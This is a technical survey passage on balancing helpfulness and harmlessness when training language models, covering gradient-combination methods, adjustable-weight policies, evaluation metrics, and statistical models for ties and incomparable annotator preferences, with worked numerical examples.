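We can find how a small step affects a criterion by multiplying the step by that criterion's gradient entry by entry and adding the results. The gradients for helpfulness, (4, 1), and harmlessness, (−1, 1), sum to (3, 2). A step of (3, 2) changes helpfulness by 4 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 14 and harmlessness by −1 × 3 + 1 × 2 = −1. The total goes up by 13 even though the policy becomes less safe.

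A step in the direction (0, 1) would have improved both criteria. An established algorithm, multiple-gradient descent, finds such directions by looking for the shortest mixture of the gradients:

d = α × g_h + (1 − α) × g_s, with α between 0 and 1 chosen to make d as short as possible

Here α is 0.2 and d is (0, 1). A small step along d improves every criterion. If it failed to improve one, shifting the mixture a little toward that criterion's gradient would make it shorter, so d would not be the shortest mixture. When the shortest mixture has length zero, no small step improves every criterion, and the algorithm stops.

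| Update | Direction | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 2) | +14 | −1 |
| Shortest mixture | (0, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| GAPO | (0.13, 0.47) | +1.0 | +0.34 |
| RACO with equal weights | (0.99, 1.51) | +5.5 | +0.52 |

The directions differ in length, so only the signs and the ratios within a row are comparable.

The shortest mixture improves both criteria at the same rate, even if one is nearly as good as it can get and the other could still improve a lot. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO), Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore divide each gradient by its length before finding the shortest mixture. In the example, helpfulness then improves 2.9 times as fast as harmlessness, which is the ratio of the original gradients' lengths. Li and colleagues prove that each sufficiently small step of GAPO improves every criterion, until no small step can improve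 them all.

They tested it on Mistral-7B. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the average scores from the reward models were:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Share of responses judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Trained on helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| Shortest mixture | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
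| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |

The two specialised policies show how severe the conflict is, and GAPO did better than the starting policy on both criteria. However, storing full gradients for every criterion takes a lot of memory, so Li and colleagues used only the gradients from the network's last layer. Two criteria can agree in the last layer and conflict in other layers, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the experiment.

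GAPO also takes no weights. It stops at the first point where no step improves both criteria, and that point depends on where training started. Li and colleagues also offer P-GAPO, which lets developers set a balance by weighting the rescaled gradients before adding them. The proof doesn't extend to this version. In the two-parameter example, P-GAPO lowers harmlessness whenever helpfulness has more than about 66 per cent of the weight.

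RACO, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, tries to keep the weights and still limit the harm. It needs no reward model. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs with the loss

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

Here π is the probability that the policy gives a response and π₀ the probability under the starting policy. The loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, with β × log(π / π₀) in place of a reward model's score. RACO computes one such loss for each criterion and then takes four steps:

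1. Add the gradients using the chosen weights.
2. Within a limited distance of that sum, look for the direction that does the most for whichever criterion gains least. This gives each criterion a correction weight.
3. Cut any correction weight that exceeds the chosen weight for that criterion. If the chosen weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the latter become 0.3 and 0.2.
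4. Add the corrected mixture to the weighted sum, scaled to the allowed distance, and update the policy.

The third step is new. Chen and colleagues found that without it, the correction favored the lower-weighted criterion too much. A constant c sets the allowed distance as a share of the weighted sum's length. The row in the table uses c = 0.4, the value Chen and colleagues chose for the instruction-trained Qwen and Llama models. With c = 0.1, harmlessness in the example would still fall, so RACO reduces the damage to the losing criterion but does not always prevent it.

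Chen and colleagues also prove that wherever RACO converges, the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. This is reassuring if one trusts the weights, but plain training on the weighted loss is meant to reach the same kind of point. RACO changes the path the policy takes during training, and possibly which of several such points it reaches.

The path that training takes seems to matter in practice. In one test, Chen and colleagues used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators had judged quality, and the shorter summary counted as the more concise. The two criteria conflicted in 60 per cent of the pairs, where the better summary was the longer one, and the researchers included those pairs in training. With 80 per cent of the weight on quality, every method they compared improved the quality of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's summaries, but only RACO also improved their conciseness.

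The results on helpfulness and harmlessness were less consistent. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of two other methods, for four models and three weightings. RACO's win rates reached 79 per cent, but at least six of the 24 were below 50 per cent. Chen and colleagues point out that they had told the judge to put harmlessness first, whereas RACO sometimes gives up a little harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness. That explanation is plausible, but it also means the win rates don't measure how well each policy followed its weights.

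Fang and colleagues measured how often gradients conflict during training on helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that the two gradients pointed in broadly the same direction for most of the run. When they simply added the gradients, they recorded no conflicts. CAGrad, a conflict-averse method of the kind that RACO extends, did slightly worse than the plain sum, scoring 5.18 for helpfulness and 6.63 for harmlessness compared with 5.19 and 6.70.

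The paper's own method, ORPG, scored 5.59 and 6.90. It removes the conflicting part of each gradient. When the gradients agree, it reduces the influence of the longer one so that one criterion doesn't dominate the update, and most of the gain came from this step. This suggests that unequal influence was a bigger problem than conflict. However, the training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and few of them are likely to force a choice between helping and avoiding harm. A set with many questions like the one about painkillers might produce more conflict.

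### Separate policies, mixed at the end

PRISM, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, avoids adding the rewards at all. It trains one policy for each criterion, plus a negative policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. To write a response, the system combines their predictions word by word. A language model gives every possible next word a number, its logit, and a higher logit makes the word more probable. PRISM uses

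combined logit = Σ_k α_k × logit_k − γ × logit_negative

where the weights α_k minus γ must equal 1. Someone can change the α_k at any time without further training.

Mixing policies differs less from using a weighted sum of rewards than the slogan in the paper's title suggests. With a KL penalty, an ideal policy gives each response a probability in proportion to π₀ × exp(reward / β), as in the derivation of the log-sigmoid sum. If the reward is a weighted sum whose weights α_k add up to 1, this probability is proportional to the product of the ideal single-criterion policies, each raised to the power α_k. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding logits, so, leaving the negative policy aside, mixing ideal policies over whole responses gives the same result as mixing rewards. Mixing word by word only approximates this result.

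Any advantage must therefore come from the negative policy or from easier training. But the criteria can still interfere with one another during training. To save memory, all the policies share one language model, and a short learned prefix selects the policy. Training on any criterion changes the shared parameters, which affects the other policies too.

Liang and colleagues trained three small models on multiple-choice science questions, rewarding correct answers and the right format. Their overall score averages format, accuracy and the share of answers that satisfy both. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 62.7 when trained with PRISM and 45.0 with the best alternative, GDPO. Most of the gap comes from format. On the harder test, GPQA, 81 per cent of answers had the right format with PRISM, compared with 28 per cent with the next best method, but accuracy was 33 per cent compared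 with 31. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the overall scores were 69.3 and 68.7.

The third result, a gain of 8.0 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, appears to contain an error. It uses a GPQA average of 58.5, but the three scores that should make up that average have a mean of 47.6. With that correction, the gain is about 2.6 points.

The test closest to a real conflict used reward models for helpfulness and safety. PRISM scored best on both criteria on all three datasets, but by small margins. Its average of the two scores was 3.41 on Alpaca, compared with 3.26 for the best alternative, and 5.61 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 5.57. PRISM also takes more computation to run, because every word requires a prediction from each policy.

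### Leaving the weights open until use

The simplest way to offer a choice of balances between criteria is to train a separate policy for each set of weights. If the weights vary in steps of 10 per cent, this takes 11 training runs for two criteria and 1,001 for five.

Rewarded soups, introduced in 2023, needs only one run per criterion. Developers train a helpfulness policy and a harmlessness policy from the same starting model, then average their parameters:

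θ = w_h × θ_h + w_s × θ_s

where θ stands for all of a policy's parameters and the weights sum to 1. The result is a single policy, so it costs no more to run than an ordinary one, and a new balance takes only a new average. But averaging parameters is not the same as averaging behaviour, and nothing guarantees that the average of two good policies is the best policy for those weights.

Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) introduced, trains a policy for given weights without reinforcement learning. Its loss follows from DPO in three steps:

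1. A policy that is ideal for the weighted sum satisfies w_h × h + w_s × s = β × log(π / π₀) + a constant for the prompt, where h and s are the two scores.
2. Solving for helpfulness gives h = [β × log(π / π₀) − w_s × s] / w_h, plus a constant.
3. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss for a pair labelled for helpfulness removes the constant and leaves

loss = −log σ((1 / w_h) × [β × Δ − w_s × (s_chosen − s_rejected)])

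Here Δ is the difference in log(π / π₀) between the chosen and the rejected response. A reward model trained beforehand supplies the harmlessness scores. Suppose annotators found painkiller answer A more helpful than C, and helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weights. A's harmlessness score is 0.65 lower than C's, so the expression inside σ is 2 × β × Δ + 0.65. Before training, Δ is zero and the loss is 0.42, compared with 0.69 if the two answers were equally safe. Training therefore pushes less hard toward A. If A's score had been 0.65 higher than C's, the loss would have been 1.07, and training would have pushed harder.

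The same harmlessness model can be used for every weighting, but each weighting requires training a separate policy, which takes about as much compute as ordinary DPO.

One policy can cover all the weightings if it takes the weights as input. During training, the system draws weights at random, puts them in the prompt and rewards the policy for responses that score well under those weights. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) describes a format in which a prompt begins with "Helpfulness: 0.5, Harmlessness: 0.5". Directional preference alignment, an early method from 2024, samples several responses and trains on those that score highest for the given weights. MO-ODPO (2025) samples two responses, labels the one with the higher weighted sum as preferred, and applies the DPO loss.

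A policy can learn to ignore the weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce MO-ODPO with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The policy scored about the same whatever weights the prompt contained, and more training raised the scores slightly but didn't make them vary more with the weights. The scores did vary in the original experiments, which used a larger model and trained all of its parameters, so the paper attributes the failure to its own smaller setup.

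*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents MOC, which adds a penalty meant to prevent this. MOC still trains the policy to maximise the weighted sum, but penalises it when its average scores are too far from the weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the penalty is smallest when the average scores are close to 0.7 and 0.3. In a small game in which an agent collects fish and wood, policies trained on weighted sums tended to collect mostly one of the two, while those trained with MOC stayed close to the requested proportions.

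The penalty can also discourage improvement. A policy that averaged 0.9 on both criteria would dominate one that averaged 0.7 and 0.3, but the second would receive the smaller penalty. The scores and weights must also be on the same scale to be meaningfully compared.

### Comparing one front with another

A method that offers many balances between the criteria produces either a set of policies or one policy with many settings, so researchers have to compare whole sets. They plot the average scores at each setting and measure three things.

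The usual measure of quality is the hypervolume, the area that the points dominate relative to a reference point. With a reference of zero on both scores, the painkiller answers A, B and C together dominate an area of 0.505. Without B the area is 0.40, so B raises the hypervolume even though it is a compromise that no weighted sum would choose. But the result depends heavily on the reference point. With a reference of 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.30 for harmlessness, B alone accounts for the whole area.

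Kendall's tau measures control. It compares every pair of settings and checks whether the one with more weight on a criterion also produces results that favor that criterion more. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. The third measure, spread, is the average distance between the points.

He and colleagues compared MOC with three alternatives on Llama 2, including Rewards-in-Context, which puts target scores in the prompt. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the results were:

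| Method | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 10.2 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 9.3 | 0.91 | 1.36 |
| Separate policy for each weighting | 9.0 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.9 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

MOC had the largest hypervolume and spread. Its lead over rewarded soups in control is tiny, since a tau of 0.96 over 11 settings means that one of the 55 pairs was in the wrong order. He and colleagues trained separate policies for only five weightings, and fewer points tend to cover less area, so the hypervolume comparison is somewhat unfair to that method. All the scores came from reward models, so none of the measures shows whether a person would notice the difference between two settings.

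### Does this respect the user's choice?

He and colleagues present adjustable weights as a way to fit a model to each person's preferences. An adjustable policy gives users more say than a fixed one, and may be all they need for humour or length, but they have to supply exact weights. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes this requirement for PARM, another method that takes weights as input. Among the painkiller answers, the winner switches from A to C when harmlessness gets about 52 per cent of the weight, and hardly anyone could say whether they want it to get more or less than that.

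He and colleagues suggest adding a module that translates plain instructions into weights. Users would no longer have to think of a number, but they wouldn't have chosen the one used, because an instruction such as "Be careful but useful" is compatible with a weight on either side of 52 per cent.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, train a small network to produce the weights from the prompt. Part of its training signal is a set of target weights computed from the scores of the policy's own responses, with higher-scoring criteria getting more weight. With a standard setting, answer A would give helpfulness a target weight of 65 per cent, and answer C would give it 32 per cent. These targets reflect what the policy wrote rather than what the user wanted. They may still make training steadier, which is Xu and colleagues' main reason for using them.

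It is also unclear who should choose the weight on harmlessness. If users choose it, someone planning an overdose could set it to zero. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum, but then the developer has made the most important decision, which is how low the weight can go.

Finally, any exact weighting produces a complete ranking of responses, so these methods do too. In MO-ODPO's training, for example, a response that leads by 0.01 gets the same label as one that leads by 0.5. MOC's penalty applies to average scores and doesn't rank single responses, but the weighted sum used with it does. A user can enter 40 per cent for harmlessness and get a policy trained to prefer A, or enter 60 per cent and get one trained to prefer C, but none of these methods accepts a range, such as 40 to 60 per cent, that would leave A and C unranked.

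## What should be done with pairs that annotators cannot rank?

The labels used to train a reward model rarely allow for an unranked pair either. An annotator who finds neither painkiller answer A nor C better must still decide how to handle the pair, and the developer must decide how to use the result.

| Treatment of the pair | What the reward model learns about A and C | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
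| Make the annotator pick one | One is better | Whether the annotator meant it |
| Discard the pair | Nothing | That the pair was hard to rank |
| Keep a pair only if one response wins on every criterion | Nothing, even if the annotator could rank them | How people trade one criterion against another |
| Record a tie | Their scores should be close | The difference between equal and incomparable |

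### What a forced choice records

Suppose four annotators compare A and C, and all of them pick A. The first thinks A is better. The second thinks the two are equally good and picks A because it is on the left. The third suspects that one is better but doesn't know enough about the drug to tell which, so she guesses. The fourth knows all the relevant facts, finds the answers incomparable, and picks A because she has to pick something. The dataset contains four identical labels, so the Bradley-Terry loss treats them the same.

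Forcing annotators to choose would do limited damage if they settled hard cases by tossing a coin. Suppose 88 per cent of annotators would choose one response over another, which corresponds to a score difference of 2. If 30 per cent of the labels were coin tosses, the share would drop to 77 per cent and the difference to about 1.2. The same response would still rank higher, but the reward model would need more labels to learn the order.

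But annotators in a hurry may choose by habit instead of at random, for example by picking the longer response. A habit that many annotators share doesn't cancel out, so training on the hardest pairs would make the reward model favor longer responses.

### Are forced choices less reliable?

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports two economics experiments on what happens when people can decline to choose. The options were five headsets with similar prices but different strengths. Participants saw 26 menus, each offering two to five of the headsets. One group had to pick from every menu, while the other could also click "I'm not choosing now".

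At the end, the experimenters drew one menu at random for each person, who then chose from it again. One participant in four received the chosen headset. Declining the first time cost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Switching to a different headset cost £4 or £6, so declining was less expensive than picking carelessly and switching later.

A person is inconsistent if they pick headset x when y is available, and on another menu pick y when x is available. Among people who had to choose, 57 per cent were never inconsistent, compared with 71 per cent of those who could decline. The difference is statistically significant when the two experiments are combined (p = 0.018), but not in either one alone.

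Costa-Gomes and colleagues had excluded 58 people who declined even when only one headset was on offer. All of them came from the group that could decline, so excluding them might have skewed the comparison. The *Supplement to “Choice, deferral, and consistency”* (2022) adds them back, along with a few people whose choices had looked random. The figures are then 56 and 72 per cent, so the exclusions don't explain the result.

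A more serious problem is that people who decline make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues estimated that someone picking at random from the same menus would look consistent almost never in the forced group and about 10 per cent of the time in the group that could decline. Subtracting these rates leaves 57 per cent for the forced group and 61 per cent for the other, so most of the original 14-point gap may come from choosing less often.

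A rough calculation for single choices supports the same conclusion. Full consistency would have required removing an average of 0.88 choices per person in the forced group and 0.65 in the group that could decline. That is about 3.4 per cent of the choices made in the first group and 3 per cent in the second. A developer who added a "decline" button might therefore get only slightly more reliable labels on the pairs that people still ranked.

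The effect was much larger for participants who said in a questionnaire that they find decisions hard. Among the most indecisive third, 47 per cent were consistent when forced to choose and 78 per cent when they could decline. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent. We would expect this if forcing a choice makes people invent preferences they don't have, although indecisive people probably also made fewer choices when they could decline.

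Practice made the forced group more consistent, reducing the odds of an inconsistent choice by about 5 per cent with each new menu. Professional annotators might improve in the same way, but they keep seeing new responses, whereas these participants chose repeatedly among the same five headsets. A third experiment, with money lotteries, found no overall difference between the groups.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues also asked what rule the decliners followed. They compared a complete ranking with a model of incomplete preferences, in which a person picks an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise declines. One participant, for example, preferred each of two headsets to two others, but declined to choose between the first two and declined again when offered all four.

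About a third of the participants who could decline to choose did so at least once, and the incomplete model fitted 81 per cent of these people better than the complete model did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the complete model has no option to decline and so every refusal counts as an error against it. The incomplete model fitted only 30 per cent of the decliners perfectly. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that these results don't prove that anyone's preferences were incomplete.

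People may also decline to rank a pair for different reasons, which a single "decline" button would not distinguish. Drago and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Tversky and Shafir, who found that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict, and a 1997 study by Dhar, who found the same when the options are similarly attractive.

*Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), a follow-up to *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, describes an experiment that separates indifference from incomparability. In it, 282 people chose from 50 menus of gift cards and could select several options at once. Selecting every option meant accepting any of them, possibly at random, so someone who found them equally good lost nothing by doing so. Some participants could also decline to choose for a small fee.

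A model with incomplete preferences fitted 21 per cent of the participants best, and a complete ranking fitted another 35 per cent. In nearly two-thirds of the first group, participants' choices distinguished ties from incomparable options. An annotation tool could record the same distinction with one button for "either is fine" and another for "I can't rank these". An annotator who is torn might still click "either is fine" to move on, so some labels could be wrong.

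### Discarding the pair

Developers usually throw away pairs that an annotator couldn't rank. Drago and colleagues trace the practice to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) and point out that this practice treats a refusal to rank as the annotator's mistake.

The effect of dropping pairs depends on which pairs are dropped. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, dropped about two-thirds of their comparisons. They gave four language models 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with six different sets of passages, only three of which contained the passage needed to answer. The four responses in each of the 600 cases made 3,600 pairs to compare.

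Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the responses, and a strict order of criteria picked the winner:

1. Did the response attempt an answer when the passages supported one, and abstain when they didn't?
2. Was it faithful to the passages?
3. Was it correct?
4. Was it complete?

Franzone and colleagues compared responses on several criteria in order, and the first criterion on which two responses differed decided the comparison. If the passages lacked the answer, only the first criterion in the order counted. They discarded ties, which left 1,220 pairs.

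Many of the discarded pairs were probably of little use, such as those in which both responses correctly abstained. But two responses that both invented an answer also tied, even if one was far more misleading. The choice of judge also affected which pairs were kept. When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the pairs from other models' labels, 91.7 per cent kept the same winner and 1.2 per cent reversed. The remaining 7 per cent presumably became ties.

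The strict order of the criteria turned every conflict between them into a clear preference, so none of the discarded pairs was a conflict of this kind. A response that follows the passages but reaches the wrong conclusion ranks above a correct one that goes beyond them, because faithfulness comes before correctness. A lawyer might well find those two responses incomparable, but the procedure has no way to record that.

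Discarding the pairs that annotators cannot rank can also leave an accidental pattern in the remaining pairs. For example, when the passages lacked the answer, nearly every remaining pair compared a refusal with an attempted answer, and the two usually differ in length. Franzone and colleagues found that length differences were an important source of bias, and adding pairs with balanced lengths substantially improved their reward models.

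The greatest cost of discarding hard pairs is that they contain the most information about how people weigh the criteria. If an annotator uses a weighted sum, each label on the painkiller answers limits the weight that harmlessness can have:

| Label | Weight on harmlessness |
|---|---|
| A is better than D | Any |
| A is better than B | Below 54% |
| B is better than A | Above 54% |
| A is better than C | Below 52% |
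| B is better than C | Below 50% |

A beats D on both criteria, so that label doesn't help determine the weight. Pairs on which the criteria conflict do narrow it down. They can also show that the annotator isn't using a weighted sum, since no weighted sum puts B ahead of both A and C. A developer who discarded these pairs might train on a weighted sum and never learn that the annotators wanted the compromise.

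An annotator's refusal to rank a pair is also informative. If someone ranks the other pairs easily but can't rank A and C, a weight of 52 per cent probably lies within the range they consider reasonable. As Drago and colleagues put it, the inability to decide shows where the objectives conflict.

### Keeping only pairs on which the criteria agree

Some researchers go further and drop pairs that annotators did rank. *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through REWARD CONSISTENCY* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) calls a pair consistent if the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one on every criterion. Of the six possible pairs of painkiller answers, only A with D and B with D are consistent.

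Xu and colleagues found that 60 per cent of the pairs in HelpSteer2 fail this test for helpfulness and harmlessness. About half would fail by chance if the harmlessness scores were unrelated to which response was chosen, so the result is weaker evidence of conflict than it may seem. The test also counts a loss of 0.01 in harmlessness the same as a loss of 0.5.

The argument for dropping inconsistent pairs is that their criteria push the policy in opposite directions during training. With a DPO-style loss, a single pair can push the policy only toward the chosen response or toward the rejected one. A criterion that agrees with the label strengthens the push toward the chosen response, and one that disagrees weakens or reverses it. Xu and colleagues prove a version of this for two existing methods, including MODPO, but only for one pair at a time. Training on a pair also changes how the policy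 responds to other prompts, so a dataset of consistent pairs could still make the policy worse on one criterion.

To test the idea, they took a Llama 3 model they had already trained to be harmless and trained it for helpfulness on different parts of UltraFeedback. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the resulting model's response to that of the model before any preference training.

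| Pairs used for helpfulness training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on the consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but lost about four-fifths of the gain in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller amount of data may explain this. But the inconsistent pairs were also only part of the dataset, and training on them produced the largest gain. It seems more likely that the filter removed much of what the policy could learn about helpfulness.

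Their full method, reward consistency sampling, therefore creates new pairs:

1. Sample eight new responses to each prompt and add the two original ones.
2. Score all ten on every criterion with reward models.
3. Keep the pairs in which one response wins on every criterion.
4. From these, choose the pair with the largest gap. When training for one criterion after another, this is the gap on the newest criterion. When training for all of them at once, it is the gap in the weighted sum.

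With new pairs made this way, the same harmless model reached a win rate of 71.1 per cent and still gave harmless responses 84.4 per cent of the time. Training for both criteria at once worked even better, with 96.3 per cent harmless responses and a win rate of 77.0 per cent. The original data gave 56.2 and 71.1 per cent.

Sampling new responses accounts for much of this improvement. Xu and colleagues also tried sampling responses and pairing the one with the highest average score with the one with the lowest, whether or not the criteria agreed. In the simultaneous test, this method reached 94.0 per cent for harmlessness and 70.1 per cent for helpfulness.

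A test on HelpSteer2 shows the effect of requiring consistency more clearly. The pair with the largest helpfulness gap was chosen either with or without the requirement. Adding the requirement raised harmlessness from 70.0 to 84.2 per cent and lowered the helpfulness win rate from 69.6 to 62.9 per cent. The trade-off therefore remains, but the requirement shifts the balance toward harmlessness by an amount that nobody chose.

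Xu and colleagues got better results by restoring a few conflicting pairs. When 5 to 10 per cent of the pairs were slightly inconsistent, helpfulness improved with little loss of harmlessness, perhaps because the policy learned something about the trade-off. Above 20 per cent, harmlessness could fall below that of competing methods.

Their evaluation also tests few hard cases. They measured harmlessness on AdvBench, a set of dangerous requests, and helpfulness on the general instructions in AlpacaEval. Few prompts in either resemble the painkiller question, where the same answer can help one reader and harm another.

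The requirement that one response win on every criterion also becomes harder to meet as developers add criteria. If the scores were independent, this would happen in half of all pairs with two criteria, one in eight with four, and one in 512 with ten. Real scores are correlated, so the share falls more slowly, and sampling more responses per prompt gives developers more chances to find such a pair.

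### Recording a tie

A developer who wants to keep an unranked pair can count it as half a win for each response. With δ as the difference between the two scores, the loss is

loss = −½ log σ(δ) − ½ log σ(−δ)

which is smallest when the scores are equal. On average, this has the same effect as a fair coin toss, without the random noise. But the reward model still can't predict how often annotators will call a tie.

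Two older statistical models give ties their own probability. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge doesn't notice differences below a threshold η:

P(first preferred) = σ(δ − η)

P(second preferred) = σ(−δ − η)

P(tie) = 1 − P(first preferred) − P(second preferred)

Davidson (1970) instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two preference probabilities, which is the square root of their product. Drago and colleagues give the formulas as

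P(first preferred) = exp(δ/2) / D

P(second preferred) = exp(−δ/2) / D

P(tie) = ν / D

where D = exp(δ/2) + exp(−δ/2) + ν, and a larger ν makes ties more common. Both models reduce to Bradley-Terry when η or ν is zero.

To compare the two models, we can set η to 0.69 and ν to 1, so that two equally good responses tie a third of the time in both. The table gives the probabilities that the judge prefers the first response, calls a tie or prefers the second.

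| Score difference | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 0.8 | 53%, 29%, 18% | 47%, 32%, 21% |
| 3 | 91%, 7%, 2% | 79%, 18%, 4% |

As the difference between two responses' scores grows, the probability of a tie falls more slowly in Davidson's model, so it suits judges who sometimes call a tie even when one response is clearly better. In both models, training on a tie label pulls the two scores together.

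Standard DPO has to treat one response as the winner, even when the pair is tied. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2025) builds both formulas into the DPO loss. According to Drago and colleagues, the paper shows that developers can then train on tied pairs without the performance drop they cause in standard DPO.

The threshold idea also extends to ordinal labels, which record how much better one response is. Suppose annotators say "slightly better" when they perceive a difference between 0.69 and 2, and "much better" when it is above 2. If the first response scores 0.8 higher than the second, they will call it much better 23 per cent of the time, and slightly better 30 per cent. They will call the pair a tie 29 per cent of the time, the second response slightly better 13 per cent, and the second response much better 6 per cent.

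An annotator who finds A and C incomparable can only choose the middle of the scale, the same rating given by annotators who find them equally good. On a scale without a midpoint, such as Anthropic's early one, the annotator has to favor one response.

A threshold makes it less harmful to record incomparable pairs as ties. Suppose there is no random noise and judges notice only score differences above 1. If A scores 0, C scores 0.6, and A+, an improved version of A, scores 1.2, the model correctly predicts that A+ beats A and that C ties with both.

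This stops working if someone improves A+ by another equally noticeable step and the result is still incomparable with C. The twice-improved answer must score more than 2 points above A, so C can't be within 1 point of both that answer and A. Any single score with one fixed threshold will therefore get at least one of these comparisons wrong. To represent such cases, a reward model needs a separate label for incomparability and more than one score.

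### One torn judge, or several who disagree?

Disagreement between annotators can also look like a near-tie, even when no annotator found the choice hard. Suppose each of three people labels 100 pairs like A and C, where one answer gives full details and the other only refers the user to a pharmacist. A nurse chooses the full details 95 times, a volunteer on a crisis line 5 times, and a third person 56 times.

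Together they choose the full details 52 per cent of the time, which a Bradley-Terry model turns into a score difference of 0.08. Three people who think the answers are almost equally good could produce the same difference. A tie button wouldn't help, because the nurse and the volunteer would hardly ever use it.

Pooling can even produce an exact tie that nobody believes in. Suppose the annotators rank three of the painkiller answers as follows:

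| Annotator | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

The third annotator thinks users should get either professional advice or all the facts, and that a partial answer is the worst option. Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each answer wins three of its six votes, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score.

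Drago and colleagues cite a general result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) that explains this. When preferences depend on something missing from the reward model's input, Bradley-Terry training in effect applies the Borda count. This voting rule gives a response one point each time an annotator ranks it above another response. In the example, each answer gets three points.

The hidden factor can be who is judging or which criterion a judge has in mind at the time. The pooled score is therefore the same whether one annotator is torn between criteria or a group of annotators disagrees, but the two cases should be handled differently. A torn annotator may need more information, or the pair may really be incomparable. In a divided group, each annotator may have a complete ranking, and the developer has to decide whose ranking to follow or train separate reward models.

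Drago and colleagues describe two further results on pooling. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) showed that a single score can't represent a population with diverse preferences, and that training a single reward model can satisfy the majority while ignoring a minority. Ge and colleagues (2024) showed that Bradley-Terry training can rank option A above option B even when every annotator prefers B.

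To help find out why annotators' choices conflict, a developer can show some pairs to the same annotator twice. If people repeat their own choices but differ from one another, the group is divided. If individuals change their choices, they may be torn, careless or indifferent. A changed choice is not always a mistake. Costa-Gomes and colleagues mention experiments by Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) in which people who faced the same decision several times chose differently, and often accepted a small cost to have the choice made at random.

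This check works only if the dataset records who gave each label. Filtering out samples on which annotators disagree, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2, removes the data the check needs.

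## Can a reward model learn that two responses are incomparable?

Drago and colleagues have worked out the statistics of a reward model with several scores and a separate label for incomparability. Wang instead suggests ranking two responses only when several weightings of the criteria agree. Both methods work in theory, and with two criteria they can leave the same pairs unranked. Neither proposal includes a test on human labels or on a language model.

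### Four labels instead of two

In the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model, an annotator gives each pair one of four labels: the first response is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Drago and colleagues developed the model to compare sequences of an agent's actions, but it can compare complete responses in the same way.

Let δ be the list of differences between the two score vectors. With two criteria, δ = (3, −3) means that the first response is 3 points more helpful and 3 points less harmless. Each label gets a score:

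first better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2

second better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2

tie: α

incomparable: γ × √d × std(δ) + β

Here d is the number of criteria, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the differences vary from one criterion to another. A larger α makes ties more common. The conflict sensitivity γ sets how strongly that variation favours "incomparable", and β sets how readily annotators use the label when there is no conflict at all. A softmax turns the four scores into probabilities:

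P(label) = exp(score of that label) / sum of exp(score) over all four labels

For two criteria, √d × std(δ) equals |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2. Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.5, β is −0.5 and the differences are (3, −3). The gain and the loss cancel, so both preference labels score 0. A tie scores 0.5, and "incomparable" scores 6/√2 − 0.5 = 3.74. The exponentials of the four scores are 1, 1, 1.65 and 42.2, so the probability of "incomparable" is 42.2 / 45.9, or 0.92.

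| Differences | First better | Second better | Tie | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 90% | 0.2% | 7% | 3% |
| (3, −3) | 2% | 2% | 4% | 92% |
| (0, 0) | 24% | 24% | 39% | 14% |
| (3, 0) | 39% | 2% | 14% | 44% |

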